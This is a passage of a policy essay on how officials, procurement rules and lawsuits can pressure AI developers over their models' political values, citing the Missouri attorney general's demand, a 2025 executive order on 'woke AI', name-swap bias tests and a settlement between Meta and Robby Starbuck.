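Some people will see a danger in all these tools, because an official who can demand explanations for a model's values can use that power to punish views the official dislikes. Events in the United States in the summer of 2025 show that this worry is real.

In July Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had given answers he considered unfair to President Trump. Someone had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and three had put Trump last. Bailey treated this as possible consumer deception and demanded records about how the companies trained their models. Microsoft received a letter even though, according to press reports, its chatbot was the one that had declined to give a ranking.

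Bailey's theory is partly sound, because a company that advertised a neutral chatbot and secretly trained it to favour one party would be deceiving its customers. But three unwelcome answers to one question are very weak evidence of that, and a ranking of presidents is mostly a matter of opinion. The demand also came from an elected official who supported the president ranked last. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use their powers to coerce companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. A demand for records can put pressure on a company even if no lawsuit follows, since answering it costs money and a more favourable ranking might persuade the official to drop it.

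Two weeks later President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order therefore applies mainly to values that developers choose, and a company can comply partly by disclosing its specification, instructions and test results. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

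In some respects this is reasonable behaviour for a customer. A government may decide what it buys, and disclosure leaves other customers free to choose differently. But the order's main example of an ideology is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which the government opposed, so its idea of neutrality isn't neutral. A developer that sells one model to everyone may also change it for everyone to keep a government contract. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government may not use funding to make organisations adopt its views as their own outside the programme it funds. It isn't clear how that ruling would apply to a model sold with the same values to every buyer.

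The objection is much stronger against some tools than others. An official needs an opinion about presidents to judge whether a model's values are acceptable, but not to check whether a company reviewed a change to its instructions, reported an incident on time or tested what it promised to test. Officials can still misuse neutral questions by putting them only to companies they dislike, so the law should fix in advance who must report, on what and when, and should leave the testing to auditors whom no elected official can dismiss.

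Auditors can't avoid every judgement about content, though. A common test of bias swaps the names of two parties in a question and checks whether the answer changes. This works for a request to write a campaign slogan, but if only one party's candidate has been convicted of fraud, accurate answers about the candidates *should* differ. Giving equal time to both sides on whether the gas chambers killed people wouldn't be neutral either. France has made it a crime to deny that they did, which the First Amendment wouldn't allow in the United States. Under the French law, a company at least knows in advance what it may not publish, whereas under a general ban on "bias", whoever enforces the ban decides.

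Private lawsuits can also put pressure on a model's values. Before Robby Starbuck sued Google, he sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot falsely said that he had taken part in the Capitol riot. They settled in August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on ideological and political bias in its AI. Any financial terms remained private. Meta could have settled his complaint by correcting the false statements about him and paying him, but the settlement also gave a campaigner with strong political views a say in how the chatbot talks to everyone about politics. Meta was free to choose its advisers and may have wanted this one. But any change made on his advice would reflect a value that Meta had chosen, and users could hold Meta to account for it only if the company told them what had changed.
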